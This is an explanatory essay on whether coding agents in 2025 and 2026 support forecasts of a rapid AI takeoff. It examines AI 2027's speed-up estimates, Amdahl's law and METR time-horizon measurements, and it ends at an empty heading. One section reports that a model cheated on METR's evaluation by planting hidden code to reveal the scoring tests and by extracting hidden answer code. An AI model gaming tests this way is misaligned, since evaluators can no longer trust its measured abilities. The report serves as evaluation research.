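# Coding agents in 2025 and 2026 as a test of the claim that automated AI research leads to a rapid takeoff

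## The argument from automated coding to rapid takeoff

Coding agents are AI systems that write, run, test and revise code over many steps with little human input. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. AI companies also use them on their own research, much of which is programming. Some forecasters expect this to lead to agents taking over the coding in AI research and then the research itself, after which AI would improve far faster than people could improve it. Takeoff is their term for the period in which AI goes from automating part of AI research to far exceeding human ability, and they consider it rapid if it takes months or a few years.

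A rapid takeoff would leave little time for safety checks, regulation or ordinary adjustment. Tom Davidson, a senior fellow at the non-profit Forethought, says in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* (2025) that going slowly matters most in the years when the worst risks from AI emerge.

### What a coding agent does

A coding agent consists of a language model, which produces text, and a program that lets the model act on a computer. Anthropic calls this program a harness in *How Claude Code works*. The harness gives the model tools for searching files, editing them and running commands, and returns the result of each action to the model as new text.

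In an example from Anthropic's developer documentation, a programmer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a file of code and the tests are short programs that check whether the code works correctly. The model first outputs a command to run the tests, and the harness runs it and returns three failures. The model then reads the faulty file and the test file, edits the code, and runs the tests again. All three pass. The model then outputs a one-line report, and the loop ends because the report contains no command. The programmer can interrupt at any stage.

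The agent could check its own work in this session because a test either passes or fails. A person had also already decided what needed doing. Anthropic warns in the same documentation that an agent without a spending or step limit does fine on well-scoped tasks but can run for a long time on an open-ended request such as "improve this codebase". Much of AI research looks more like that open-ended request.

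### How AI research proceeds

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes an AI researcher's job in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Researchers read the literature and form an idea, write code for an experiment to test it, run the experiment, interpret the result and start again. One of his examples is the residual connection, which adds a layer's input back to its output, so that part of a neural network computes f(x) + x instead of f(x). This is trivial to code, but researchers had to think of it, train networks with and without it, and judge whether the benefit would hold elsewhere.

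*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) divides the research cycle into experiment selection (having ideas, ranking them and interpreting results) and experiment implementation (coding, running and monitoring the experiment). It also describes a typical month at an AI company, in which one big training run uses most of the computing power and several teams share the rest. Each team debugs its ideas in tiny runs, does about one small run a week, and moves the ideas that work to larger tests and eventually to the big run. While one team writes code, the chips run another team's experiment. A company that writes its code faster will therefore often find its chips already in use.

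Proponents of this argument expect AI to automate implementation first, because examples of code are plentiful and code is easier to check than a choice of experiment. Choosing experiments depends on what researchers call taste, which is skill in judging which problems and experiments are worth doing and what the results mean.

### From Good's machine to AI 2027

The underlying idea dates to 1965, when the British mathematician Irving John Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. His reasoning starts with a machine that already outdoes everyone, and it leaves open how hard each new design would be.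 In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky later made that difficulty the main question. He framed it as one of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much ability a system gains by using the ability it has to improve itself.

Aschenbrenner lowered the starting requirement from mastering every intellectual activity to mastering AI research, which people do entirely on computers, without robots or laboratories. Once a system can do that job, a company can copy it. He estimated that the chips of the late 2020s could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million researchers, compared with the few hundred a leading company had when he wrote. He expected this roughly million-fold increase in effort to make algorithms improve only about ten times faster, which would still fit a decade of progress into a year. The speedup would be smaller than the increase in effort mainly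 because the new researchers would have to share a limited supply of computing power for their experiments.

An older objection held that the process would stall while factories built better chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) responds by holding hardware fixed and examining whether better software alone could sustain the acceleration. Forethought calls that outcome a software intelligence explosion, meaning runaway improvement of AI through better algorithms, data and training methods, with no additional chips. In its model, progress speeds up because better AI does better research, but slows down as the easy discoveries run out. Forethought judged that the first effect is probably stronger.

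Both works concentrate on what happens once AI can do all of the research. AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, gives a dated account of how a fictional company called OpenBrain gets there. The first milestone is the superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding in AI research as well as the best human engineer, much faster, and cheaply enough to run in many copies. Fully automating coding makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve only about four times faster, and the company keeps its human researchers because its agents still lack research taste. It then extends automation from coding to the rest of research by using the superhuman coders to build training exercises in the skills that the agents lack.

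### The five premises

Put together, the argument needs five things to be true.

1. Agents take over the coding in AI research and the running of experiments.
2. This makes the people who do the research much faster, and then AI progress as a whole.
3. Agents acquire research taste.
4. A fixed amount of computing power does not cap the gains.
5. Each gain in AI ability yields enough further gains to outrun diminishing returns.

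The argument can fail at any of these points, and the result depends on which one. If agents lack research taste, human scientists would still direct the work of very fast engineering teams, and progress would depend on how quickly the scientists could think. If computing power is the limit, automated researchers would spend their time waiting for experiments to finish, no matter how many researchers a company ran.

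A failure of the fifth premise would weaken the argument less than it seems to. Aschenbrenner borrows a distinction from the economics of growth between a growth effect, which keeps progress accelerating, and a level effect, a single large jump after which progress returns to its old pace. A millionfold increase in research effort might produce a jump large enough to take AI well past human ability, even if progress then slowed. The fourth premise is also stricter than real conditions, because companies will keep buying chips. Forethought notes that this makes some kind of intelligence explosion more likely than its software-only analysis implies.

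Critics differ over which premise is weak. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, told Transformer in 2025 that AI was very far from doing even fairly simple software engineering by itself, and that automating research effort alone would not drive enormous progress without more computing power. The second objection would hold even if agents coded perfectly, whereas the first was about the agents of 2025 and can become outdated as agents improve. Davidson, who takes the prospect of an explosion seriously, agreed that limited computing power was the strongest objection to it.

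### Faster people and faster progress

The second premise links uplift to the progress multiplier, two quantities that are easy to confuse. Uplift is how many times more work a person gets done with AI than without it. The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it, holding computing power fixed. Under Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition, a company that achieves in one week with AI what would have taken it five weeks without has a multiplier of 5.

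An engineer who finishes three times as many tasks has an uplift of 3. But the company's progress multiplier may stay close to 1 if the extra tasks have little value or if experiments still have to wait for chips. The multiplier accounts for everything that takes calendar time, including the hours an experiment runs, which people can do little to shorten.

The multiplier covers only software progress, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach the same capability. *AI 2027* attributes about half of current AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power. On that split, a multiplier of 2 would make AI progress as a whole about 1.5 times as fast.

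A high multiplier also doesn't mean that progress will last. The same authors imagine that the cost of training a GPT-4-class model has been halving every year and automation then raises the multiplier to 100. The cost would then halve every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have hit hard limits after five to ten more halvings, automated researchers would hit the same limits within weeks.

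### Amdahl's law

A rule from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, shows how the speed-up of one part of a job affects the whole. Suppose that a job takes one unit of time, that a share p of it can go faster, and that this share goes s times faster. The accelerated part now takes p/s and the rest still takes 1 − p, so that

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If agents do 40 percent of the work in AI research eight times faster, then p = 0.4 and s = 8. The research then takes 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65 of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.5. Giving the agents a larger share of the work would help far more than making them faster. Even if they did their 40 percent instantly, the speed-up would be only about 1.7.

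| Share of work accelerated | Speed-up if that share goes 8 times faster | Speed-up if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 70% | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 4.7 | 10 |
| 99% | 7.5 | 100 |

Most of the speedup comes from automating the last parts of a job. If the automated work takes no time, automating the first 90 percent of the job makes it ten times faster, and automating the next 9 percent makes it ten times faster again. Aschenbrenner similarly argues that when 70 percent of something is automated, the remaining 30 percent soon becomes the bottleneck.

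The formula also helps interpret experts' guesses. Transformer reported on interview research in which experts estimated that progress would become two to 20 times faster. If the automated part takes no time, a speed-up of 2 means half the process still runs at its old speed, and a speed-up of 20 means only a twentieth does. The experts therefore disagree largely about how much of the process would still run at its old speed. That part need not be human work. For example, if waiting for experiments takes up 30 percent of the total time, instant and flawless thinking would make research at most about 3.3 times faster.

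Amdahl's law is a rough guide here because it assumes that the job stays the same. Agents can create new work. If checking their output added a tenth of the original time to the example above, the speed-up would fall from 1.5 to 1.3. Researchers can also reorganise the job to save time. Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to put enormous effort into checking code before it runs, and colleagues at AI companies agreed with him that avoiding careless bugs and low-value experiments could cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. Abundant labour would then shrink the part of the job that it cannot speed up directly.

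### What counts as evidence

Suppose a company finds that AI makes its research 1.5 times faster. That result is equally consistent with agents soon doing 99 percent of the work and with agents stalling at half. A modest speed-up under partial automation therefore neither refutes nor confirms the prediction of a large speed-up under full automation.

The forecasters gave figures for the stages in between, which makes it harder to explain away disappointing numbers, as they could otherwise do. Aschenbrenner expected work to go 1.5 to 2 times faster in 2026 or 2027. He expected progress to be at least three times faster a year later, when AI could automate more than 90 percent of the research, and at least ten times faster a year after that. AI 2027 puts OpenBrain's multiplier at 1.5 in early 2026. If a company reached the stated level of automation but its speedup was well below these figures,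 that would be evidence against the forecasts.

The work still left to people is a better guide to whether a rapid takeoff will follow than the size of the coding speed-up. It matters whether people's share of the job shrinks as agents improve or only changes, for instance from writing code to reviewing it, and whether researchers who code faster then wait longer for chips. The kind of task agents succeed at also matters. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) objects that most tests of automated research use narrow tasks with a checkable answer, while real research involves unclear criteria for success, backtracking and unconventional approaches. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the same difference as a reason to expect coding to be automated first. A high score on checkable tasks is therefore good evidence for the first premise but weak evidence that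 agents are acquiring research taste.

Much of the most relevant evidence comes from the AI companies. Only they can observe their own research directly, but they also benefit from looking advanced. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its work, but wrote "We are not there yet" about AI developing its own successor fully autonomously. Figures for the share of code that AI writes need particular care. If coding takes up 40 percent of a company's research time, agents that did four-fifths of that coding instantly would make the research less than 1.5 times faster.

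## How AI 2027 estimated the speed-up from automated coding

*Takeoff Forecast*, the supplement that Kokotajlo and Lifland published with AI 2027 in April 2025, estimates that fully automated coding would make AI software improve about five times faster. In the scenario itself, the factor is four. Most of the forecast's inputs are guesses, and a few come from small surveys of AI researchers.

### The four milestones

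Kokotajlo and Lifland divide takeoff into four milestones, the first of which is the superhuman coder. A company reaches this milestone if it could use 5 percent of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. Only the time to finish a task counts, so an agent need not think or write 30 times faster. The tasks include implementing experiments but exclude having ideas and setting priorities. Kokotajlo and Lifland chose 5 percent because they expected companies to use roughly that share of their computing power to automate research by the time they reached this milestone.

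The definition of a superhuman coder doesn't require research taste, though the first one would have some. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) guessed that its taste would at least match that of the median researcher at a leading company. The takeoff forecast puts it at only the 25th percentile.

A superhuman AI researcher does the whole job of the best human researcher, again in 30 times the numbers and at 30 times the speed. A superintelligent AI researcher leads the best human researcher by twice as much as that researcher leads the company's median researcher. Artificial superintelligence has a comparable lead over the best professionals at every cognitive task.

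| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to next milestone (median and 80% range) | Calendar time to next milestone (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years (1.5 to 10), plus a 15% chance of no gap | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | – |

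The human-only time is how long the company's researchers would need to reach the next milestone with the same chips and no help from AI systems newer than 2024. Dividing this time by the progress multiplier gives the calendar time. The division is valid because people and AI start from the same point and face the same remaining problems.

### Building the figure of five

Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster. A factor of 30 follows from the definition of a superhuman coder, and the rest comes from the extra copies and their higher skill. They expected research as a whole to speed up much less. To estimate that speed-up, they listed four gains and one loss from having so much coding labour, and guessed a range for each.

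| Factor | Guessed range | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritisation | 1.5 to 3 | 2.12 |
| Smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.55 |
| Less waste | 1.2 to 2 | 1.55 |
| Fancier experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.28 |
| Lack of diversity | 0.8 to 1 | 0.89 |
| Product | | 5.8 |

Flexible prioritisation is the largest factor. Suppose five teams each get a fifth of the chips. Giving one team all of them would make it only about 1.5 times faster today, because the chips would be mostly idle while the team wrote code. If coding took almost no time, the team could start each experiment soon after the last one finished and go about five times faster. The company could then finish its most valuable project first. It would have no more chips than before, so the gain depends on how much more valuable that project is than the others and on whether the company can identify it in advance.

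The company could also favour research that needs little computing power. Agents could waste less of it by checking experiments for bugs before they start. They could also stop experiments once the outcome is clear, whereas even medium-sized ones at leading companies commonly run overnight with nobody watching. "Fancier" experiments would test more variables at once. The last factor reduces the estimated speed-up, because copies of one model could all miss a problem that a mixed group of engineers might catch.

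The geometric midpoint of a range is the square root of the product of its two ends, which suits factors that are multiplied together. The five midpoints multiply to 5.8, the forecasters' central estimate. Their 90 percent range of 3.4 to 10 follows if the errors in the five guesses are unrelated. But someone who is too optimistic about one factor may well be too optimistic about all of them. The product would be 1.9 if every factor were at its low end and 18 if every factor were at its high end.

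Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on a fivefold speed-up and called it "just a guess". They thought it could be too low because superhuman coders would also build better training exercises and help a little with choosing experiments. It could be too high because time spent thinking and planning might hold research back sooner than they expected.

### Why the estimate depends on reorganisation

By Amdahl's law, instant coding alone makes research five times faster only if coding takes up 80 percent of research time. The forecasters' examples suggest a much smaller share. If five times as many chips make a team 1.5 times faster, then experiments take up about 42 percent of its time, and removing all the other work, including the thinking, would make the team only 2.4 times faster.

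Another of Lifland and Jurkovic's examples gives an even lower ceiling. They suggested that a 50 percent rise in researchers' productivity might speed up algorithmic progress by 15 percent, after allowing for limited computing power. On those numbers, the researchers' work makes up about 39 percent of the process, and even infinitely fast researchers would speed it up by a factor of only 1.6.

The rest of the factor of five has to come from reorganising research. All four gains in the table come from getting more out of the same chips, and none is simply time saved on writing code. A company that writes code much faster but doesn't change its teams, its experiments or how it shares chips should therefore see little of the predicted gain.

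Kokotajlo and Lifland reject the idea that Amdahl's law sets a firm ceiling. They imagine an AI that chooses experiments far better than people do but can't speed up implementation, which takes half of researchers' time. Such an AI could still more than double the rate of progress, because researchers would learn more from each experiment. This is a good argument for large multipliers at the later milestones. It gives weaker support to the earlier multiplier of five, because people still choose most of the experiments at that stage.

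### The surveys behind the figure of 25

Superhuman AI researchers would choose experiments as well as implement them. With the chips that Kokotajlo and Lifland projected for 2027, 5 percent of the company's computing power would run the equivalent of 50,000 such researchers, each 30 times faster than the best human. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the resulting multiplier in three ways. One way was to extend the list of factors they had used for coding, which gave 417, a figure they thought was too high.

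For the second estimate, they began with a company whose existing researchers all work 30 times faster. Relative to their working speed, these researchers have a thirtieth of the computing power they had before. Two informal polls gave some idea of how much that would hurt:

- In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median answer was that ten times the computing power would make research between 1.2 and 2 times faster.
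- Six AI safety researchers on Slack gave a median of 1.18 for the same question. With a tenth of the computing power, their median answer was that they would work at 60 percent of their current pace, with individual answers from 20 to 100 percent.

Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that research at leading companies relies more on computing power than safety research does, so they lowered the 60 percent to 40. If a tenfold cut leaves 40 percent of the pace, a thirtyfold cut leaves

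0.4^(log 30 / log 10)

of it. They gave the result as 22 percent, and 30 times 22 percent is about 7. The formula actually gives 26 percent, which would raise the 7 to nearly 8. The guess of 40 percent matters far more than this slip. The Slack group's median of 60 percent would have given a multiplier of 14, and its lowest answer, 20 percent, would have given less than 3.

They then multiplied the 7 by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best one, and roughly halved the result for lack of diversity, which gave 26. To get the 2.5, they asked eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25. They assumed that a real company already has half of that advantage, so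 they took the square root, which is 2.5.

The third estimate uses a survey from March 2024, in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined having 30 AI copies of each colleague, all working 30 times as fast. They expected overall AI progress to become 1.5 to 20 times faster, with a geometric mean of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this because software accounts for only about half of AI progress, then multiplied it by 2.5 for the higher quality of the researchers, which gave 24.

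AI 2027 chose 25 after its two estimates, 26 and 24, came out closer than expected. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both estimates include the same factor of 2.5, which came from eight people. The 90 percent ranges are also very wide, at 8 to 139 and 5 to 112.

The March 2024 survey also gives a reason to doubt the figure of five. Its respondents separately estimated the gains from better debugging, better prioritisation and similar changes. Multiplying their answers gives about 14, almost three times the speed-up the same people gave when asked directly. The figure of five also came from multiplying separate guesses, as did the rejected figure of 417, and there is no second estimate to check the figure of five against.

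The later multipliers also use the survey of eight. Its median answer was that, from research taste alone, a company of the best researchers would progress 3.25 times faster than a company of median ones. A superintelligent AI researcher is above the best human by twice the gap between the best and median researchers, so the multiplier rises by a factor of 3.25 squared, or about 10, from 25 to 250. Kokotajlo and Lifland then multiplied by 8 for artificial superintelligence.

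### How four years become 0.3

Kokotajlo and Lifland weighed four possibilities to estimate how long people would take, without AI help, to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. They gave a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, or nearly one. They gave a 25 percent chance that it would need new training exercises but no extra computing power, in which case people would need about two years. They gave a 30 percent chance that the exercises would need much more computing power, and a 30 percent chance that the gap was a scientific problem, such as getting AI to learn from less data, and guessed about five years for each. They expected years rather than decades mainly because game-playing AI had overcome several similar barriers in about ten years.

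At a constant multiplier of 5, work that would take humans alone four years would take 0.8 years. But in the forecast, the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 as the AI approaches the next milestone. If it rises by a steady percentage with each step of progress, the work would take about 0.4 years. The simulation's median is 0.3 years, partly because it includes the 15 percent chance of no gap. Four professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave a median of 0.55 years.

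Lowering the starting multiplier from 5 to 2 raises the result only from 0.4 to about 0.7 years. An error in the human-only time changes the result proportionally, so a problem that would take people 15 years would take about 1.5 years. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland called the human-only times rougher than the multipliers. He thought the method's biggest weakness was that it's hard to know how to ask anyone about those times.

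The next human-only time, 19 years, comes from a formula. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that building an AI equal to the company's median researcher takes ten years' worth of research, and that reaching a superhuman one takes five more. The second step therefore multiplies total research by 1.5, from 10 years' worth to 15. They assumed that the following milestone would take twice as many doublings of total research, which means multiplying it by 1.5² = 2.25. The extra research is 15 × 2.25 − 15, or about 19 years. If the second step had taken ten years instead of five, the result would have been 60 years.

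In December 2025, AI 2027 added a notice that its forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. The simulation also treats the multipliers as exact, so its date ranges leave out the uncertainty about whether the true multiplier is 5, 2 or 10.

### Criticism and replies

Steve Newman, who writes about AI but doesn't work for an AI company, criticised the forecast in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). He admired its thoroughness but objected that it chains many guesses together, so people should trust the final result much less than any single step. He also doubted the multipliers, because Amdahl's law often starts to matter when engineers try to make a system just twice as fast, and a 2,000-fold speed-up would be impossible if there were even a small task that AI couldn't accelerate. AI companies also clean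 data, design tests and manage training runs, and Newman expected some of this work to be hard to automate.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the definitions of the milestones rule this out. A superhuman AI researcher must be at least competitive with the best people at any task that would otherwise hold research up, and would do it 30 times faster. Newman accepted this and withdrew his objection in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, though he still found the highest multipliers hard to believe. Greenblatt's reply fully covers only the later milestones, because a superhuman coder leaves the work outside engineering to people. Amdahl's law therefore still applies to the estimated fivefold speed-up.

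Newman also said he might lengthen his estimates because a demanding definition makes a milestone harder to reach. In the same discussion, Lifland said that coding projects that take people months have few intermediate results a computer can check, so he expected AI to automate coding only a little before it mastered less checkable skills. Newman inferred that a superhuman coder would have to be close to a general human-level AI. If he is right, the superhuman coder will arrive later than a narrow coding tool would, but with fewer skills left to learn.

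Greenblatt thought critics should focus on computing power instead. He suggested that much better research taste and flawless implementation could make a fixed amount of computing power more than 100 times as useful. He still considered AI 2027's multipliers too high, but he also thought its estimates of how long humans would take without AI help were somewhat too long. On balance, he expected a somewhat slower takeoff than the one in AI 2027, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

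In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland defend large speed-ups by imagining the opposite case. A company with a leading laboratory's computing power but far fewer researchers and much less time would presumably make much less progress. A company with many fast automated researchers should then make much more. The two cases aren't exactly symmetrical, because laboratories have organised their work around today's balance of people and chips, and a large change in either direction would disrupt that work.

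Greenblatt doubted that AI research works well only within a narrow range of computing power, because the computing power it uses had grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012. A reader raised another objection in the comments on *Slow corporations*, saying that the real limit might be the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, and that this number had not grown.

By 2026 Lifland expected limits on how much extra coding labour could speed up research. He told AXRP that in his group's newer model, even unlimited coding labour makes research only about 15 times faster, because experiment compute and research taste stay fixed. The 2025 estimates were 5 times for a superhuman coder and 25 times for a superhuman researcher. He thought a very fast takeoff, if one happened, would come mostly from improvements in research taste.

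## What coding agents could do by late 2026

By late 2026 the best coding agents could finish self-contained software tasks that take a skilled person about a working week. Inside OpenAI, agents completed slightly under half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Both results are evidence about the first premise, that agents will take over coding and running experiments in AI research. Much of the gap between the two results exists because test tasks differ from real work.

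### From suggesting code to delegating it

Until early 2025, programmers mostly asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the output into their files. Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025, and OpenAI's Codex followed that spring. Both let the model run its own code instead of only suggesting it. Anthropic says its engineers began producing more code when Claude could run code, and that their output grew faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer.

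By mid-2026 agents were also delegating hours of work to other agents. Single runs had grown long too. In late 2025 Anthropic claimed that Claude could work for more than 30 hours without help and build a whole messaging app like Slack, as Luisa Rodriguez recalls in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

People still made most of the decisions about what to build. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counted as finished. Claude made about 80 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. A typical session had about four prompts, and each set off around ten actions, sometimes more than a hundred. Over those seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code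 fell from 33 to 19 percent, while the share spent deploying, running and monitoring software rose from 14 to 21 percent. The study excludes sessions that run without a person present, so it probably understates how independently agents work.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026, and compared Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The models have changed quickly, and most of the detailed evidence on coding agents comes from earlier ones.

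### How METR measures time horizons

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the best-known measure of agents' progress, the time horizon. This is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. A simple form of the curve is

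p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 percent horizon, the value of t at which p is one half.

The horizon is much shorter if users need higher reliability. METR first estimated a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5, but its 80 percent horizon was only 25 minutes (tdo 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those two values make k about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would complete a fifth of tasks that take a person 12.5 hours, but would reach 99 percent success only on tasks that take about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

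A 50 percent success rate is also more useful than it sounds. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An engineer who learns which tasks an agent can do will therefore get better results than the average success rate.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, so an agent may run for much less or much more time than its horizon. METR says agents are typically "several times faster" than people on the tasks they complete. Claude's 30-hour run doesn't imply a 30-hour horizon. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at a little over five hours.

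### From one hour to a working week

In January 2026 METR (2026) recalculated its horizons with a larger set of 228 tasks. The table combines those results with two later ones that Anthropic cites.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
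| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

METR corrected an error in its curve fitting in March 2026, so the January values aren't strictly comparable with the later ones. The measured horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR changed the task set, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by more than half.

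METR originally found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With the new tasks, they doubled every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. Anthropic gives a doubling time of roughly four months, but it puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 1.5 hours, while METR puts it at one hour. Growth from 1.5 to 12 hours in a year implies a doubling every four months, and growth from 1 to 12 hours implies one every 3.3 months. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in each horizon.

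Equal proportional increases in the time horizon don't always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 AI models and found that tasks lasting from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the growth between GPT-4 and early 2025 fell in this easier range, so the growth since then is more impressive than the same number of doublings before it.

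The measurements became less reliable as the models improved. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of them; the rest were estimates. The newest models could also do most of the tasks, which left too few failures to estimate well the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR therefore warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. Claude Mythos Preview's "at least 16 hours" is a lower bound at the end of the reliable range, and how far the model could go beyond it is unknown.

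### The effect of cheating on the score

Models can also score well without doing the task. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with its standard agent program. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR was using to score it. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

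| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The lowest and highest values differ by a factor of about 24, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. METR considered none of the three values robust. It believed that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far ahead of the best existing models, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied.

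The standard method, which counts cheating as failure, makes the most sense for judging whether agents can take over coding, because a company gains nothing from a program that passes its tests but doesn't work. The method may still underestimate what a model can do, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating. METR also thinks that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat.

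METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models continued to improve exponentially on some tasks but did worse where success depended on judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. This account is second-hand, but the figures fit the earlier trend.

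### Success rates on real research work

METR's tasks are easier to define than most real work. METR also measures each task's length by how long it takes people who are new to it. An engineer who already knows the code could often finish sooner, and might need much less than two hours for a "two-hour" task.

OpenAI has measured agents on its own researchers' work. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the share of tasks agents completed rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. The rates varied widely by type of work. The table also includes two figures that the Russian technology site iXBT relayed in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

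| Type of work at OpenAI | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The two lowest rates are for building software, the part of the job that proponents of a rapid takeoff expected AI to automate first. Building tasks may be longer than monitoring tasks, which would lower their rates. OpenAI also warns that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks were harder, the figures understate the improvement.

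The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such data should replace METR's chart as a guide to automated research. He estimates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI estimate has already been adjusted upward for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores give 80 percent horizons 33 to 41 times longer. Naam found that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend or the original AI 2027 scenario would predict.

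OpenAI's figures support part of his case. Suppose that the two groups of tasks take a person about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, and that success follows the same kind of curve as in METR's tests. The 50 percent horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling roughly every five months. The 80 percent horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. Each curve is based on two points, and the 80 percent values lie well outside the range of the data. Still, the estimates suggest that agents became much more likely to succeed at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

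A plausible explanation for that pattern is that a fixed share of real tasks fails because the request was unclear or a tool broke, so even a much better model would struggle to reach 80 percent. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove such failures, but it can't establish exactly how many there were. They still matter to a company as much as any other failures, because someone has to notice them and step in.

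### What the share of AI-written code counts

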